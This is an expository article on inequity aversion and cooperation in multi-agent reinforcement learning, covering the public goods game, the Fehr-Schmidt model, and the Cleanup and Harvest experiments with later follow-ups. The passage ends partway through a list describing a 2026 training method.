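# Inequity aversion and public goods dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning

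## From the public goods game to sequential social dilemmas, up to 2017

A social dilemma is a situation in which people who each follow their own interest end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Economists have studied such dilemmas for decades by having volunteers play small games for money. Since 2017 computer scientists, many of them at DeepMind, have rebuilt the dilemmas as simple video games for learning programs to play. Their work belongs to multi-agent reinforcement learning, the study of several programs that learn by trial and error in a shared world. One of its best-known ideas, inequity aversion, comes from behavioural economics. It is a preference that lowers a player's utility, or satisfaction, when its reward differs from the rewards of others. Experiments in 2018 gave learning programs this preference, and they built on games and definitions from 2017 that had grown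 out of a much simpler game.

### The public goods game

Five players each hold 10 tokens, which they can exchange for money at the end. Each decides in private how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter doubles whatever is in the pot and divides it equally among all five, including anyone who contributed nothing.

If everyone contributes everything, the pot of 50 becomes 100 and each player leaves with 20. If nobody contributes, each leaves with 10. If four players contribute everything and one contributes nothing, the pot of 40 becomes 80, each share is 16, and the free-rider leaves with 26 while the contributors leave with 16. A lone contributor does worst. Her 10 tokens become 20, and she leaves with 4 while the other four players leave with 14 each.

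Each token in the pot returns 0.4 to the player who gave it and 1.6 to the rest of the group. The giver therefore loses 0.6 on every token, which makes contributing nothing a dominant strategy, the best choice whatever the others do. Universal free-riding is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a state in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The same conflict between individual and group interest exists for any multiplier greater than one and smaller than the number of players.

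Real people do not play this way. *Public Goods*, Ledyard's 1993 survey of the experiments, describes a similar game in which four students hold $5 each and the experimenter again doubles the pot. Total contributions generally fell between $8 and $12, or 40% to 60% of what would be best for the group. When the same people play repeatedly, contributions decline but rarely fall to zero. *The stability of conditional cooperation* divides the early explanations into two groups. In the first, players are mostly selfish and need time to understand the game. In the second, they care about something besides their own money, such as reciprocity or equality. Inequity aversion belongs to the second group.

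The pot is an example of a public goods dilemma, in which each person gives up something of their own to provide something that everyone shares. A fishery is an example of a commons dilemma. The fish are already there, and each boat gains by catching more, but the stock collapses if all boats fish freely. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, built one game of each type, because somebody must do work at a personal loss to supply a public good, whereas a commons survives if people hold back.

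### Policies and Markov games

In the laboratory a player cooperates by putting money in an envelope, but looking after a fishery takes thousands of small decisions, none of which counts as cooperating by itself. Reinforcement learning can model this kind of behaviour. A learning agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a number called a reward. Over many repetitions it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in the long run. The resulting rule, which maps observations to actions, is called its policy.

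A Markov game is the standard mathematical setting for several such agents. At each time step the world is in some state, and each agent sees part of it. All agents act at once. Their joint action, together with chance, determines the next state and a separate reward for each agent. An agent tries to maximise the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is its own reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. DeepMind's experiments of 2017 used a default of 0.99, at which a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one.

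### Greed, fear and the definition of 2017

The link between these Markov games and the older theory of social dilemmas came from Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. They began with the matrix game, in which two players each choose once between cooperating and defecting. Four payoffs describe it. R is the reward each player gets when both cooperate, and P the punishment each gets when both defect. If only one of them defects, the defector gets T, the temptation, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff. The game is a social dilemma when:

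1. R > P, so that mutual cooperation beats mutual defection;
2. R > S, so that mutual cooperation beats being the sucker;
3. 2R > T + S, so that mutual cooperation beats an even chance of being the exploiter or the sucker;
4. T > R ("greed"), or P > S ("fear"), or both.

Greed and fear are names for differences between payoffs. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity*, which uses the same terms, states that they don't imply any thought or emotion. The classic game the players face depends on which of the two is present, as the example payoffs in Leibo and colleagues' paper show.

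| Game | R | S | T | P | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In a Markov game, the same action can serve cooperation or defection, so Leibo and colleagues applied these labels to whole policies. The agents in their experiments could step in four directions, turn left or right, fire a beam or stand still, and a step forward might be part of a friendly plan or a hostile one. Their definition uses two disjoint sets of policies, one cooperative and one defecting. R is the long-run discounted payoff to each player when both follow cooperative policies, and the other three payoffs are defined in the same way. A sequential social dilemma is a Markov game, together with these two sets of policies, in which the four payoffs satisfy the inequalities from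 at least one state.

Cooperativeness comes in degrees, so a researcher applying the definition has to pick a measurable behaviour, such as how often an agent fires, and set two thresholds on it. Policies that fall between the thresholds count as neither cooperative nor defecting. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) still uses the definition, with the inequalities written out separately for each player.

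### Gathering and Wolfpack

Leibo and colleagues tested the idea in two games, each played by two learning agents on a small two-dimensional grid. In Gathering, the agents collect apples worth 1 point each, and every apple reappears after a fixed delay. An agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the rival from the game for a set time. Firing earns no points by itself, so the only reason for an agent to do it is to have the apples to itself while the rival is gone.

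In Wolfpack, the two agents are wolves chasing prey. When one touches the prey, every wolf within a certain radius receives a reward, which is larger if both are within it. The idea is that two wolves can defend a carcass from scavengers better than one.

Each agent was a deep Q-network, which estimates how much reward will follow from each available action. The agent usually took the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes took a random one to explore. The networks were tiny by later standards, with two hidden layers of 32 units. Both agents were selfish learners, meaning each trained only on its own reward. Each treated the other as part of its environment, without trying to model what the other was learning.

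After 40 million training steps, agents in Gathering fired more often when apples were scarce because they reappeared slowly, or when a hit removed the rival for longer. In Wolfpack, a larger bonus for hunting together and a larger capture radius both raised the average number of wolves present at a capture. Some pairs of wolves met first and then went after the prey, while in others one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner.

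To find out whether these games were social dilemmas in the sense of the definition, Leibo and colleagues filled in what they called an empirical payoff matrix:

1. They trained agents under different conditions and sorted the resulting policies. For Gathering, policies from worlds with many apples and short removals served as cooperators, and policies from worlds with few apples and long removals served as defectors.
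2. They drew policies from the two groups and matched them for an episode: cooperator with cooperator, cooperator with defector, and so on.
3. They entered the rewards in the corresponding cells of a two-by-two matrix.
4. They repeated the matches until the averages settled, which gave estimates of R, P, S and T.

Where Gathering met the conditions for a social dilemma, it was mostly a Prisoner's Dilemma. Greed arises because a player who removes a peaceful rival takes all the apples. Fear arises because two aggressive players tend to take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, whereas a peaceful player facing an aggressive one never does. Wolfpack produced all three classic games, depending on its settings. Some settings of both Gathering and Wolfpack produced no dilemma. Such a matrix describes the particular policies used to build it, so a more skilful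 cooperator, trained in some other way, could change the numbers.

Larger neural networks made agents defect more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack, the result that did most to justify the new framework. *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, DeepMind's account for general readers (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017), adds that in Gathering this held at every level of scarcity tested. Picking apples in peace takes little skill, while hitting a moving rival takes a lot, so extra capacity in Gathering mostly improves an agent's aim. In Wolfpack, hunting alone is simpler than coordinating with a partner, so extra capacity helps agents cooperate.

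A matrix game cannot represent this difference. Its players choose "cooperate" or "defect", and the choice takes effect perfectly and without effort. Both games can reduce to a Prisoner's Dilemma, and a theorist who kept only that matrix would expect the same behaviour in both. Adjusting the four payoffs would not help, because they measure the results of policies the players have already mastered, not how hard those policies were to learn.

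In both games, agents that gave more weight to the future defected more, and agents with a larger store of past experience to learn from defected less. Patience probably increased defection because, in Gathering, the gain from removing a rival comes only later. This contrasts with a familiar result in the theory of repeated games, where patience tends to support cooperation.

It is doubtful that this work tells us much about people. The account for general readers likens the agents to the perfectly rational actor of economic theory, while the paper more cautiously treats the model as covering only the part of cooperation that comes from habit. The paper's reading fits better, since these agents did not reason about each other.

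Neither Gathering nor Wolfpack is a public goods game. In Gathering, no player can give up reward to make more apples grow, and cooperating means leaving the other player alone. In Wolfpack, a wolf that joins a hunt receives its own reward immediately, and wolves far from the capture get nothing. Gathering is not quite a commons dilemma either, because the apples grow back on a fixed schedule no matter how many the players pick.

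### Twelve agents and a shared orchard

A few months later, *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) introduced a resource that players could destroy. Twelve deep Q-network agents collected apples, which regrew only near other apples. At each step, an empty spot had a 10% chance of producing a new apple if more than four apples were nearby, 5% if there were three or four, 1% if there were one or two, and zero if there were none. If the agents stripped a patch bare, it stayed bare until the episode ended, after 1,000 steps. The agents again had a beam, and a single hit removed its target for 25 steps. Harvest, the commons game of 2018, is a variant of this design.

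A single agent on a small map learned to harvest sustainably. A group of twelve went through three phases. For roughly the first 900 episodes, the agents were clumsy, apples stayed plentiful and the total harvest was high. Then they became good at collecting apples and depleted the supply. At the worst point, the apples ran out about halfway through the episode, and the agents gathered less than half as many as they had at the start, when they moved at random. From around episode 1,500, the harvest recovered and eventually rose slightly above its original level.

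The agents had learned to shoot each other with a beam rather than to show restraint. With several of them out of the game at any moment, fewer agents were harvesting and the orchard had time to regrow. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents' behaviour was much less sustainable.

In a further experiment, Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one of the twelve agents. It took over a territory, drove the others out and harvested its patch sustainably, while the other eleven exhausted most of the rest of the map. Walls had a similar effect when all agents could fire. On maps whose regions had a single entrance, the agent that first learned to guard one took far more than the others. That advantage faded if the regions were equally fertile but persisted if one was richer. Perolat and colleagues pointed to human parallels, including fisheries that people have divided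 into territories. Their main finding is that agents can learn to sustain a commons by trial and error alone, although here they did so through exclusion and at some cost to equality.

An agent's own score would have revealed little of this, so Perolat and colleagues introduced several measures for the group. Three of them became standard:

- Collective return is the total reward of all agents. The paper describes it in words as an average over players, but its formula divides the total by the number of time steps, and it is wise to check the units before comparing figures from different papers.
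- Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, the usual index of income inequality. For N agents with returns R₁ to R_N it is E = 1 − (Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|) / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ), and it equals 1 when all earn the same.
- Sustainability is the average time step at which agents collect their rewards. In an episode of 1,000 steps a steady harvest gives about 500, and an orchard that dies early gives much less.

A fourth measure, peace, tracked how many agents were still in play and not sitting out a hit.

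A high equality score means little unless the collective return is also high. In the five-player public goods game, equality is exactly 1 both when everyone contributes and when no one does, and it falls to 0.91 when one player free-rides.

### Schelling diagrams

The two-by-two matrix does not extend well to larger groups, because five players with two choices each already produce 32 combinations, and twelve produce 4,096. Perolat and colleagues instead used a diagram from Schelling's *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973). Schelling, an economist, studied either-or choices, such as whether to wear a helmet, in which one person's best choice depends on how many others make the same choice. He assumed that only the number of others matters, not who they are, so two curves can describe the whole game.

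For the game with the pot, the horizontal axis shows x, the number of the other four players who contribute, and the vertical axis shows what the remaining player earns. If she contributes, she earns C(x) = 4(x + 1), a straight line that rises from 4 to 20. If she keeps her tokens, she earns D(x) = 10 + 4x, a parallel line that rises from 10 to 26. The free-rider's line is always 6 points higher, so free-riding is dominant. Both lines rise, so every player is better off when more of the others contribute. The game is a dilemma because each player does best by free-riding, yet everyone earns 10 if all free-ride (the left end of the upper line) and 20 if all contribute (the right end of the lower line).

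Schelling also asked how small a group could profit from cooperating while everyone else defects. Here the smallest such group is three players, who earn 12 each, more than the 10 each would have if nobody contributed. The two free-riders earn 22 each.

Hughes and colleagues based their definition for many players on this diagram. A Markov game with N players, together with a set of cooperative policies and a separate set of defecting ones, is a sequential social dilemma under three conditions. Their paper switches between counting all cooperators and counting only the others. *OpenSocialJax* (2026), a recent set of such games for language-model agents, has a cleaner notation with the same C and D as above, and in those terms the conditions are:

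1. Mutual cooperation beats mutual defection: C(N − 1) > D(0). In the example, 20 > 10.
2. Mutual cooperation beats being the only cooperator: C(N − 1) > C(0), or 20 > 4.
3. Defecting pays more than cooperating when few others cooperate (fear), when many do (greed), or both. The example has both, since 10 > 4 and 26 > 20.

The third two-player inequality, 2R > T + S, has no counterpart here. With two players, the diagram reproduces the classic games. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the defector's line is always above the cooperator's. In Chicken, the defector's line is higher only on the right, and in Stag Hunt only on the left.

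Researchers cannot work out the payoff curves of a video game on paper, so they have to create players who reliably fill each role and let them play. Perolat and colleagues compared agents that used the beam with agents that did not. Late in training, agents that used it earned more reward no matter how many others refrained, so the equilibrium was for everyone to use it, although the group's total reward would have been highest with seven players refraining. Hughes and colleagues forced some players to free-ride in their game Cleanup by removing their ability to clean a polluted river, the game's public good. *OpenSocialJax* instead assigned the roles through written instructions to a language model.

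The resulting curves need not resemble the parallel lines of the public goods game. The *OpenSocialJax* version of Cleanup has greed but no fear. No apples grow without cleaning, so a lone cleaner among free-riders earns more than anyone does when the whole group free-rides. A purely selfish player would have reason to clean if no one else did, so a little cleaning in such a game is weak evidence that the agents care about one another.

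## Inequity-averse agents in Cleanup and Harvest, 2018

A player who cares only about money will always keep her tokens in the five-player game with the pot. In laboratory versions, most people end up free-riding, but most contribute once they can pay to punish free-riders. To explain both results with a single preference, the economists Fehr and Schmidt proposed in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999) that some people, though not all, will give up money to reduce inequality between themselves and others.

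### A formula for envy and guilt

In their model, player i's utility is

Uᵢ = xᵢ − (αᵢ / (n − 1)) Σⱼ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − (βᵢ / (n − 1)) Σⱼ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

where xᵢ is her own payoff, n is the number of players and each sum runs over the other players. The α term, disadvantageous inequity aversion, takes the amount by which each richer player is ahead of her, averages it over all the others and multiplies it by α. The β term, advantageous inequity aversion, does the same with the amounts by which she is ahead. Loosely, α measures envy and β measures guilt. Inequality among the other players does not enter the formula.

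Fehr and Schmidt assumed that β is between 0 and 1 and no larger than α, because people seem to mind being behind more than being ahead. In a two-player game, a richer player with a β of 0.5 is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the poorer player. With a β of 1, she would throw a dollar away just to shrink her lead, which they found implausible. They set no upper limit on α. A poorer player with an α of 4 will give up a dollar if doing so reduces her opponent's payoff by $1.25.

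In the five-player game, a lone free-rider earns 26 and the four contributors earn 16 each. She is 10 ahead of each of them, so her utility is 26 − 10β. If she contributes too, all five earn 20 and neither penalty applies. Contributing is therefore at least as good for her if β is at least 0.6. More generally, this holds if the return on a token (here 0.4) plus β is at least 1.

Envy further lowers a lone contributor's utility. She earns 4 while the others earn 14, so her utility is 4 − 10α, compared with 10 if she had kept her tokens. Envy also makes cooperation fragile among players who feel guilt. Suppose one of the five always free-rides. Each of the four contributors then has a utility of 16 − 2.5α. If one of them stops contributing, she earns 22, which is 10 more than each of the three remaining contributors, and her utility is 22 − 7.5β. Under Fehr and Schmidt's limits on α and β,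 stopping is always better, so one selfish player is enough to make everybody free-ride.

When players can punish free-riders, envy can support contributions instead of undermining them. Suppose a contributor can pay 1 token to take 10 from the lone free-rider. She falls to 15, the free-rider falls to 16, and she is now 1 behind each of the other four players. Her utility changes from 16 − 2.5α to 15 − α, which is an improvement if α is above two-thirds. A free-rider who expects this will contribute, because contributing leaves him with 20 instead of 16. Fehr and Schmidt proved that one sufficiently envious player can sustain full contributions by punishing, provided she also has enough guilt to contribute herself. Universal free-riding remains a possible equilibrium, though they thought players would settle on full contributions.

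To test the model against real behaviour, they estimated the weights from a bargaining game and applied them to public goods experiments with four players. By their estimate, about 40% of people have a β of 0.6, and 40% have an α of 1 or more. In a typical experiment without punishment, this gives a random group about a 3% chance of containing four players willing to contribute. With punishment, the chance that a group can sustain cooperation rises to 61%. The experimental results roughly matched these predictions. In the final round without punishment, 73% of people gave nothing, while in an experiment with punishment, about 80% gave everything.

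### Comparing rewards over time

The 1999 formula compares final payoffs, but in a video game rewards arrive at different moments. If one agent eats an apple at step 10 and another does so at step 11, a step-by-step comparison finds inequality twice, although each has eaten one apple. Hughes and colleagues therefore compared smoothed rewards, running sums in which older rewards count for less. Agent j's smoothed reward at step t is

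eⱼ(t) = γλ eⱼ(t − 1) + rⱼ(t)

where rⱼ is the agent's reward from the game, γ is the discount factor and λ is another constant that the experimenter chooses. The product γλ, the smoothing factor, is the share of the old sum that survives each step. For N agents, the reward that agent i learns from is

uᵢ(t) = rᵢ(t) − (αᵢ / (N − 1)) Σⱼ max(eⱼ(t) − eᵢ(t), 0) − (βᵢ / (N − 1)) Σⱼ max(eᵢ(t) − eⱼ(t), 0)

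The last term in the 2018 paper has a misprinted index, which *Fairness over Equality* gives correctly. To allow the comparison, Hughes and colleagues let each agent observe every other agent's smoothed reward at each step.

A β of 0.05 is much smaller than the 0.6 in the pot game, but it can have a large effect because an agent that collects an apple incurs the penalty at every step until the apple's contribution to its sum has decayed. If the smoothing factor is 0.95, the apple contributes 1 at first, 0.95 one step later, then 0.9025, and these contributions total about 20. If the others earn nothing in the meantime, a β of 0.05 turns that 20 into a total penalty of 1, which cancels the value of the apple. The 0.95 is only an example, but Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with a β of 0.05 and an α of 5.

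The smoothing factor therefore matters as much as the weights. In a follow-up, *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) used 0.975, so an apple adds a total of 40 to the smoothed reward over time. The settings in *Fairness over Equality* multiply to about 0.89, so an apple adds about 9. The same β would produce a penalty more than four times as large with the 0.975 factor, so it makes little sense to compare weights across papers without checking the smoothing factor.

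Hughes and colleagues first tried the formula in three small games modelled on the dictator game, in which one person decides how much money to give another. Two agents sat in separate rooms and could affect each other only by pressing a button:

- In Dictate apples, the left agent had all the apples and could send whatever it had not yet eaten to the right room.
- In Give apples, the left agent had twice as many as the right and could create more for the right agent at no cost to itself.
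- In Take apples, the left agent again had twice as many, and the right agent could destroy those not yet eaten.

An agent that maximises its own reward has no reason to press any of these buttons, and the selfish learners behaved accordingly. Agents with the guilt term pressed the button much more often in Give apples and Dictate apples, even though pressing it in Dictate apples could only lose them apples. Agents with the envy term pressed it in Take apples, although they gained no apples from it. The formula thus had the intended effects, at least when agents only had to learn about a single button.

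### The rules of Cleanup and Harvest

Five agents play in each of the two larger games, and each sees only a 15-by-15 window of the grid. An episode lasts 1,000 steps. Apples are worth 1 point each. Agents can also fire a beam that fines whoever it hits. The sender loses 1 point for a hit and nothing for a miss, while an agent that is hit loses 50. A fined agent stays in play, unlike one hit in the orchard of Perolat and colleagues, so fines protect apples only if agents change their behaviour to avoid them.

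Cleanup has an apple field watered by a river some distance away. Waste appears in the river with a probability of 0.5 at each step until it covers 40% of the water. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up, and stop growing at 40%. Episodes begin just above 40% waste, with no apples, so an agent must clean the river before any of them can eat. Each agent has a second beam that removes waste but earns no reward. An agent does best by staying in the field while others clean. A formula in the paper's appendix makes apples grow faster as waste increases, but this must be an error, since cleaning would then be pointless.

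Harvest follows the same regrowth principle as Perolat and colleagues' orchard, with different probabilities. They depend on how many apples lie within two squares of an empty spot, counted along the grid:

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | never |
| 1 | 0.005 | 200 steps |
| 2 | 0.02 | 50 steps |
| 3 or more | 0.05 | 20 steps |

The waiting times are calculated for a fixed number of nearby apples. A careful group picks apples where they are dense and leaves those that link patches.

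Hughes and colleagues call both games intertemporal social dilemmas. Over a short enough period, defecting is always an agent's best choice, but it harms the group later. To confirm that Harvest is a dilemma, the researchers forced some agents to cooperate by preventing them from picking apples in sparse areas, then drew the game's Schelling diagram.

### What the agents learned

The agents learned using asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C), in which a neural network learns both to estimate future reward and to choose actions. Each agent had 24 copies playing at once to gather experience faster. Selfish agents trained this way failed to reach good outcomes for the group in either game.

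In Cleanup, the guilt term led groups of five agents to solutions in which two of them steadily removed large amounts of waste and the collective return was high. The paper's explanation is that an agent ahead of the others can reduce its penalty fastest by cleaning, because cleaning produces apples for the others to eat. This worked only when all five agents had the guilt term.

Envy did not help in Cleanup. An envious agent can fine those who stay in the apple field, which makes staying there less attractive but doesn't make cleaning more attractive. The fined agent still has to discover by trial and error that the group needs a beam fired at a distant river.

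In Harvest, the result was nearly the opposite. Guilt in all five agents produced only a small improvement. The size of an agent's lead depends on the exact arrangement of apples, which changes quickly, so the penalty is a noisy signal of over-picking. Also, if all five agents strip the orchard at the same speed, they stay equal and the formula produces no penalty.

Envy worked much better in Harvest, and one envious agent in five was enough. It fined agents that were over-picking, and they learned to leave enough apples for the orchard to last. This resembles the 1999 result, in which a single envious player can keep a group cooperating. The group ate far more apples than selfish learners did, but each fine destroyed 51 points, the value of 51 apples, and fines wiped out a large part of the benefit. Hughes and colleagues note that laboratory experiments with people have found similar waste.

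In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) list final collective rewards of 275 in Cleanup and 750 in Harvest for the inequity-averse agents, compared with 89 and 485 for their own selfish learners. The comparison is approximate because the scores come from separate studies.

In some Harvest runs, one agent never learns to collect apples, which leaves more for the other four and makes sustainable harvesting easier. The group then scores very well even though no agent has learned restraint. Jaques and colleagues excluded these runs and say that Hughes and colleagues did the same. This seems reasonable, but it means the Harvest scores describe only the groups in which every agent learned to collect apples.

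### Why the timing of the penalty matters

An agent that over-picks in Harvest gets its apple immediately, but the harm comes perhaps hundreds of steps later and affects all five agents. To learn restraint from its own reward, the agent would have to connect the two despite thousands of other actions in between, which is a problem of temporal credit assignment. Hughes and colleagues argue that inequity aversion eases this problem by acting as an "early warning system". An agent receives the guilt penalty as soon as it pulls ahead, and the envy penalty as soon as it falls behind, so any fine follows soon after the over-picking.

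They tested this by delaying the penalty. Delayed guilt no longer raised the collective return in Cleanup, and delayed envy no longer led to effective policing in Harvest. This is good evidence that the penalties work as training signals, not just by changing what the agents ultimately want. It does not establish that the penalties help agents anticipate long-term damage, because a delay makes any signal harder to learn from.

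An appendix to the paper adds a simple mathematical argument. In a large group, let each cooperator earn c in the short run and each defector earn d, where d is larger. If a share s of the group cooperates, a guilty defector's payoff falls to

d − β(d − c)s

The appendix swaps the letters α and β, so this formula's β appears there as α. Cooperating yields more than defecting when βs is greater than 1. If nobody cooperates, s is 0 and the guilt penalty disappears, so guilt can support cooperation only after some agents have started cooperating for other reasons. Hughes and colleagues think this happens in Cleanup, where several agents clean early in training, but not in Harvest, where agents first learn to grab apples.

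The same condition requires a β above 1, which is more than Fehr and Schmidt allowed. Smoothing probably lets a much smaller β satisfy it, because each reward continues to incur a penalty on later steps. With the decay factor of 0.975 that Wang and colleagues used, a β of 0.05 produces a total penalty of 2 for an apple worth 1, if the others earn nothing.

The argument for envy is weaker because it assumes that fines fall mostly on defectors. Hughes and colleagues offer two reasons to expect this. In Harvest, an agent that moves away from a punisher may also be leaving apples to regrow, and punishers have reason not to fine one another because the target may retaliate. Both reasons are plausible, but they explain how established policing could protect the orchard, not how agents come to police.

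### Limits the paper admitted

An early version of Hughes and colleagues' paper had the bolder title *Inequity aversion resolves intertemporal social dilemmas*. The conference version changed "resolves" to "improves cooperation in", which is closer to the evidence, since each kind of inequity aversion worked well in only one of the two games. A conference referee thought the results looked cherry-picked and saw too little reason to expect them to hold in other games and settings. The referee changed the paper's score after the authors replied, but two games were still a narrow basis for a general claim.

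Another referee recommended acceptance but questioned the method's purpose, since a designer who controls every agent could train them all on the group's total reward. Hughes and colleagues answered that they were studying how cooperation arises among individuals with their own interests, and that training on total reward would assume that question away. It would also reward agents for what their teammates had done, a problem that grows with group size.

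The referee pointed out that if the designer controls only some of the agents, guilt leaves those agents open to exploitation, and the paper concedes this. A guilty agent holds back or cleans when it is ahead, and the guilt term does not stop a selfish neighbour from eating the resulting apples.

The agents' design has two other limitations. The agents respond to rewards others have already received, not to predictions of what others will do, which can mislead them in games where luck has a large effect on rewards. Hughes and colleagues also chose by hand how many agents in each group were inequity-averse, and they warned that this choice needs particular care in games where players' outcomes are asymmetric.

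## Later tests of inequity aversion and its rivals, 2019 to 2026

After 2018, researchers proposed several other ways to make selfish learners cooperate, and most tested them in Cleanup or Harvest. More recently, some have retrained the inequity-averse agents with newer algorithms, different group sizes and unequal rewards. The finding that guilt helps agents cooperate in Cleanup has held up fairly well, but the results for envy in Harvest conflict.

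### Rivals of 2019 and 2020

In 2019, Wang and colleagues used simulated evolution to design the preference. A small neural network turned the agents' smoothed rewards into an extra reward to learn from, and selection favoured networks whose groups earned the most. This worked well when all players in a game shared one network, but poorly when each player had its own network and was matched with random partners.

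Also in 2019, *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, by Eccles and colleagues, mixed selfish learners with imitators. The imitators learned to be about as helpful as the selfish agents. Because the imitators returned their good behaviour, the selfish agents learned that behaving well benefited them.

In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (2020), McKee and colleagues borrowed from psychology the concept of social value orientation, a preference for a particular ratio between one's own reward and the rewards of others, expressed as an angle. Agents trained in groups with mixed angles tended to develop better policies than agents trained in uniform groups.

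Also in 2020, Yang and colleagues' *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* let agents reward each other. Each agent chose what rewards to give by estimating how they would change what the recipient learned, and how that would affect the giver's own later reward. In small two-player versions of Cleanup, one agent learned to clean while the other ate apples and rewarded it for cleaning. These pairs earned more than pairs of inequity-averse agents.

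### How much reward to share

A simpler remedy is to make agents give away part of what they earn. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, tested it in a suite of nine games that run on graphics processors, including Cleanup and Harvest with seven agents each. An agent keeps a share s of every reward and divides the rest equally among the other n − 1 agents. The sharing ratio compares what an agent gains when someone else earns a reward with what it gains when it earns the same reward itself:

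ratio = (1 − s) / ((n − 1)s)

With seven agents, a ratio of 0.5 means that each keeps a quarter of its reward and gives an eighth to each of the other six. At a ratio of 0 agents are purely selfish. At 1 each receives a seventh of everything, which amounts to a common reward. The returns were:

| Sharing ratio | Cleanup | Harvest, open map |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (individual reward) | 0 | 67 |
| 0.25 | 1,260 | 70 |
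| 0.5 | 1,780 | 283 |
| 0.75 | 1,310 | 393 |
| 1 (common reward) | 970 | 420 |

In this version of Cleanup, apples grow only if at least three agents clean, so a selfish agent that tries cleaning alone earns nothing from it. Reward sharing gives cleaners part of every apple the others eat. Under a fully common reward, however, an agent receives the same seventh of an apple whether it ate the apple, cleaned the river or did nothing, so it has trouble learning which of its actions helped and can free-ride on the others' work. At a ratio of 0.5, an apple is still worth twice as much to the agent that eats it as to each of the others.

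The standard deviations in Cleanup were 340 at a ratio of 0.5 and 410 at 0.75, so the exact peak is uncertain, but the advantage over a common reward is large. The conference referee suggested in 2018 that a designer could train every agent on the group's total reward. That was the best way to raise the total in Harvest, but not in Cleanup. The Harvest result may be because any private gain from an apple gives an agent an incentive to take the last one in a patch. Guo and colleagues note that less sharing was enough on Harvest maps with separate rooms, where restraint is easier.

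They also tested social value orientation. An agent's learning reward was

Uᵢ = rᵢ − w |θ* − θ|

where θ* is the angle it prefers, w is a weight, and θ is the arctangent of the others' average reward divided by its own. An agent with a preferred angle of 0 degrees wants all the reward for itself, and one with 90 degrees wants it all to go to the others. The angle closest in spirit to inequity aversion is 45 degrees, at which the agent wants to earn exactly as much as the others do on average.

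In Cleanup, the 45-degree agents earned about 51, compared with 1,060 at 67.5 degrees and 1,411 at 90. In Harvest, they earned 68, slightly less than the 80 earned by agents at 0 degrees. The comparison is biased towards altruism because the researchers tuned w at 90 degrees and used the same value for every other angle. There is still good reason to expect equality to be a weak guide here, because a group whose members all earn equally little satisfies it perfectly. The suite did not include inequity aversion itself.

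Altruistic agents can be exploited, as Hughes and colleagues conceded guilty agents can. Guo and colleagues mixed agents trained on a common reward with selfish ones. On the open Harvest map, a single selfish agent severely cut the others' returns by taking the last apples while they held back. Imitators should be harder to exploit because they stop helping when their partners do.

### Guilt and the cleaner's missing apples

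Inequity aversion has a problem in Cleanup because the formula counts only rewards that agents have already received. An agent that has just cleaned the river therefore counts as poorer than one that has just eaten, even though apples are about to grow for the cleaner. An agent penalized for being ahead can reduce its lead by cleaning, as the 2018 agents did, or by not eating.

In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) retrained the 2018 learner with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that limits how far a policy can change in one update. With a strong guilt weight, the agents harvested nothing in any tuning run, so the researchers chose a weak one. For groups of three and seven, they set it to 0.03 and gave envy no weight. This is close to the 0.05 that worked best in 2018, though the smoothing may differ.

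With the weak weight, five agents earned 964 per episode, compared with 248 for selfish learners. This is good independent support for the claim that guilt helps in Cleanup. Groups of three also earned much more than selfish learners (820 compared with 373), but groups of seven earned only slightly more (345 compared with 313).

One response is to compare what agents can expect to earn. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, did this with a utility that combines altruism and fairness. The paper is laid out for a 2022 conference but appeared online in July 2026, so the experiments are probably older than the other recent ones. For two agents with future returns R₁ and R₂, the first agent's utility is

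u = (αR₁^ρ + (1 − α)R₂^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here α measures selfishness, not envy, and a ρ below 1 makes unequal returns less attractive. If α and ρ are both 0.5, returns of 10 and 10 give a utility of 10, while returns of 20 and 0 give 5.

Wei and colleagues trained pairs of agents in a version of Cleanup where the cleaning beam failed half the time. Both agents became regular cleaners in nine of ten runs with the new utility, but in only two of ten with inequity aversion. Pairs with the new utility earned 0.31 per step, compared with 0.14 for inequity-averse pairs and 0.12 for selfish ones. Since agents with the new utility also valued each other's rewards directly, the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from looking ahead.

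Mohamed and colleagues kept the 1999 formula and changed the numbers that go into it. Their agents never receive each other's rewards. Training works as follows:

1. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from what it observed, what it did and what it observed next.
2. It applies this model to the observations and actions of every other agent, to estimate what it would have earned in their place.
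3. It adds up the estimates into a smoothed reward for each agent.
4. It adds a look-ahead, which is the future reward it would expect for itself if it were in the other agent's position.
5. It calculates guilt and envy from these totals and learns from the result as before.

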